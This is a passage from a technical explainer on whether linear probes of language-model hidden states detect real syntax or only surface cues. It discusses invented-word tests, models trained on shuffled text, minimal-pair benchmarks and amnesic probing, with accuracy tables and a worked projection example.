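Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't conclude that the models lack syntax, because a probe trained on ordinary sentences may learn to use meaning even if the hidden states also contain a purely grammatical signal, since meaning helps with those sentences. Training the probe on sentences made with invented words would test this, but they didn't have enough of those words.

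The test also leaves many surface cues in place. The invented words have regular English endings, so the "-ed" in "povicated" still suggests a past-tense verb. Character n-grams could use such endings, but the baselines did not include them. Success on invented words would rule out reliance on word meaning, but not on endings and function words.

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) points to another surface cue, the distance between words. It tested similar probes on Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT-large, and the probes tended to link words that were close together. Putting three extra words between a subject and its verb, such as adverbs in "The mouse moves", cut accuracy on that link by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The predictability of the words made little difference.

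Diego-Simón and colleagues therefore expect such probes to handle nonsense better than long or deeply nested sentences. This seems to conflict with the large drops in performance on invented words, but the model has learned the meanings of real words, even when they appear unexpectedly. The probes identified links much more accurately than a baseline that used only distance, so they detect more than closeness.

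### Scrambled training text

The tests so far change the text that the probe receives. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) instead changed the text that the language model learned from. They trained RoBERTa models from scratch on books and Wikipedia, with the words of every sentence shuffled so that none stayed in its original position. Such a model can learn which words occur together, but has little opportunity to learn English word order.

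They also trained a model on words drawn at random according to their frequency, so even the words within a sentence were unrelated. They then tested all the models on normal English. For the tasks from Conneau and colleagues, shown in the first six rows of the table, they trained probes on the final layer.

| Test (accuracy in %) | Natural text | Shuffled sentences | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
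| Probe: tense of the main verb | 87.8 | 87.9 | 68.5 |
| Probe: number of the subject | 85.1 | 83.5 | 71.3 |
| Probe: number of the object | 75.9 | 83.4 | 66.6 |
| Probe: depth of the syntax tree | 36.0 | 40.2 | 32.5 |
| Probe: sequence of top-level phrases | 78.3 | 70.9 | 61.5 |
| Probe: swapped neighbours | 81.8 | 58.4 | 57.4 |
| No probe: verb agreement in Wikipedia sentences | 91.2 | 59.0 | 65.4 |
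| No probe: verb agreement with substituted words | 68.7 | 68.1 | 60.9 |
| No probe: constructed pairs of sentences | 88.1 | 70.7 | 50.1 |

On tense and both number tasks, probes do about as well or better when the model was trained on shuffled sentences instead of sentences in their natural order. The model trained on natural order does clearly better at identifying top-level phrases and detecting swapped neighbouring words, which depend on word order.

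The last three rows involve no trained classifier. Sinha and colleagues hid a word, usually a verb, and checked whether the model gave the correct form a higher probability than the incorrect one. On Wikipedia sentences, the model trained on shuffled text drops to 59.0%, not far above guessing, although a probe had predicted subject number from its hidden states with 83.5% accuracy. Predicting a noun's number doesn't require knowing which verb it goes with. On sentences with substituted words, the two models score about the same, but results varied so much between training runs that this comparison is weak evidence.

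A lead over word counts on tense or number is clearly poor evidence that a model has learned sentence structure. On tense and both number tasks, a probe on the shuffled-text model, which could hardly have learned English word order, beats the word-based TF-IDF classifiers of 2018 by 10 to 18 points. Its advantage probably comes from information about which words have similar uses. The character n-grams in *RuSentEval* come within about 4 points of the shuffled-text model on all three tasks. These studies used different classifiers, so the comparison is approximate.

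One reason for caution is that the final layer may be a bad place to probe the natural-text model. Its probe identified which of 1,000 words a sentence contained only 31.8% of the time, compared with 64.0% for the shuffled-text model. Probing a middle layer might have worked better on the grammatical tasks too. The method is also much less practical for a model like Llama 3.1 8B, because each of these fairly small models took up to three days on 64 graphics processors.

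### Minimal pairs

The tests without a probe compare the model's predictions for two versions of a sentence. The two versions, called a *minimal pair*, differ only in a detail that makes one of them ungrammatical, as in "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". They share a topic and most of their words, so those can't distinguish the correct version.

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* uses minimal pairs to test probes instead of the model's predictions. It trains a linear probe on 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and on copies damaged by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five neighbouring words. It then tests the probe on sentences from other collections, whose errors are usually subtler, and compares the probe's scores with the probability that the model assigns to each sentence, adjusted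 for length. The results below are for Gemma-2-9B and show the share of pairs in which the correct sentence scores higher.

| Minimal pairs | Sentence probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| English, all types (BLiMP) | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| English, subject and verb | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| English, determiner and noun | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| English, omitted words (ellipsis) | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Dutch | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Chinese | 0.62 | 0.75 |

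The probe does worse than sentence probability at picking the more plausible of two grammatical sentences, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", so it isn't just measuring how likely a sentence is. The Chinese result is the strongest evidence against a simple word-based explanation, because the probe was trained only on English. An n-gram classifier trained on the same sentences would have no weights for Chinese words.

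The study doesn't include an n-gram baseline, even for English. Random damage creates odd word pairs, and an n-gram classifier could learn some of them. I expect the classifier to do badly on errors that depend on distant words, but I can't say how badly without a test.

For minimal pairs to rule out word cues, the classifier's training data also matters. One set of examples from SyntaxGym, another of the study's test collections, contains these four sentences:

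- The farmer near the clerks knows many people. (correct)
- The farmer near the clerks know many people. (incorrect)
- The farmers near the clerk know many people. (correct)
- The farmers near the clerk knows many people. (incorrect)

In ordinary English, "clerks know" is more natural than "clerks knows". A classifier that learned this elsewhere would get all four sentences wrong. But the nearby noun always has the opposite number from the subject, so a classifier trained on these examples could get them all right by learning that "clerks knows" and "clerk know" mark correct sentences. The grammaticality probe avoids this cue because it trains on damaged newspaper and book sentences. Its AUROC on SyntaxGym is about 0.69 for Gemma-2-9B, while sentence probability is close to chance at about 0.52.

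### Removing the information

A probe could pass every test above and still detect something the model doesn't use. When *Structured but Silent* asked Llama 3.1 8B to classify the 920 ordinary requests itself, with four worked examples in the prompt, it got all three labels right for 68.0% of them, compared with 94.0% for the probes. In 29.6% of cases, the probes were right and the model's answer was wrong. The paper doesn't test whether the model uses this information when it chooses a tool, and says that such a test would require changing the hidden states.

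*Amnesic probing*, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in a paper of that name (2021), tests for use by removing a property from the hidden states:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove the part of every hidden state that lies along the probe's direction.
3. Train a new probe on the altered hidden states and remove its direction too. Repeat until a linear probe can do no better than chance.
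4. Run the rest of the model on the altered hidden states and measure how much its word predictions change.

For a probe with weights w, the second step replaces each hidden state h with

h′ = h − [(w·h) / (w·w)] w

The invented example from the start has h = (1.2, −0.5) and w = (2, 1) for a plural subject, so w·h is 1.9 and w·w is 5. Subtracting the part of h that lies along w gives h′ = h − (1.9/5)w = (0.44, −0.88), and w·h′ is 0. The same subtraction gives 0 for every sentence, so the probe gives them all the same score.

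The main objection is that removing subject number can damage other information. Suppose the model's later layers read verb tense from the first number alone. The removal changed that value from 1.2 to 0.44, so if the model now makes more mistakes, the cause could be the missing subject number or the weaker tense signal. The removal leaves a property intact only if its direction is perpendicular to w, and properties that occur together in text often have overlapping directions.

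Elazar and colleagues compared the effect of removing a property with that of removing the same number of random directions. If both do equal harm, the property probably wasn't important. This control accounts for the general harm of deleting part of a hidden state, but it can miss harm from removing tense information along with subject number, because a random direction is unlikely to overlap with tense as much as the subject-number direction does. The test can also make a model seem not to need a property it uses, because a linear method can leave information in a form that no linear probe detects but later layers can still use.

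In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data where a property such as tense couldn't help with the task. Probes still predicted the property better than chance, and much of the information came from the pre-trained word vectors. A model can therefore encode a property that its task doesn't require.

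Whether a model uses a property is a separate question from whether the property goes beyond word counts. If a model rates film reviews by detecting words like "dull", removing the direction for "dull" would change its ratings, even though an n-gram classifier could match the probe exactly. Similarly, in Chen and colleagues' chatbot, directions from probes that only matched n-gram classifiers changed what the model wrote. Another model might detect sarcasm, which word counts miss, but ignore it when choosing a rating. Its probe would outperform an n-gram classifier, but removing the sarcasm direction would not change its ratings.

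A researcher can test whether a model uses a learned property rather than word cues by changing its hidden states on texts where word counts fail. For "The label on the jars", the researcher would change only how the hidden states represent the subject's number, then check whether the model switches from "was" to "were". "Jars" is plural before and after the change, so it can't explain a switch. The researcher would also need to check that the model's other predictions, such as the verb's tense, stay the same.
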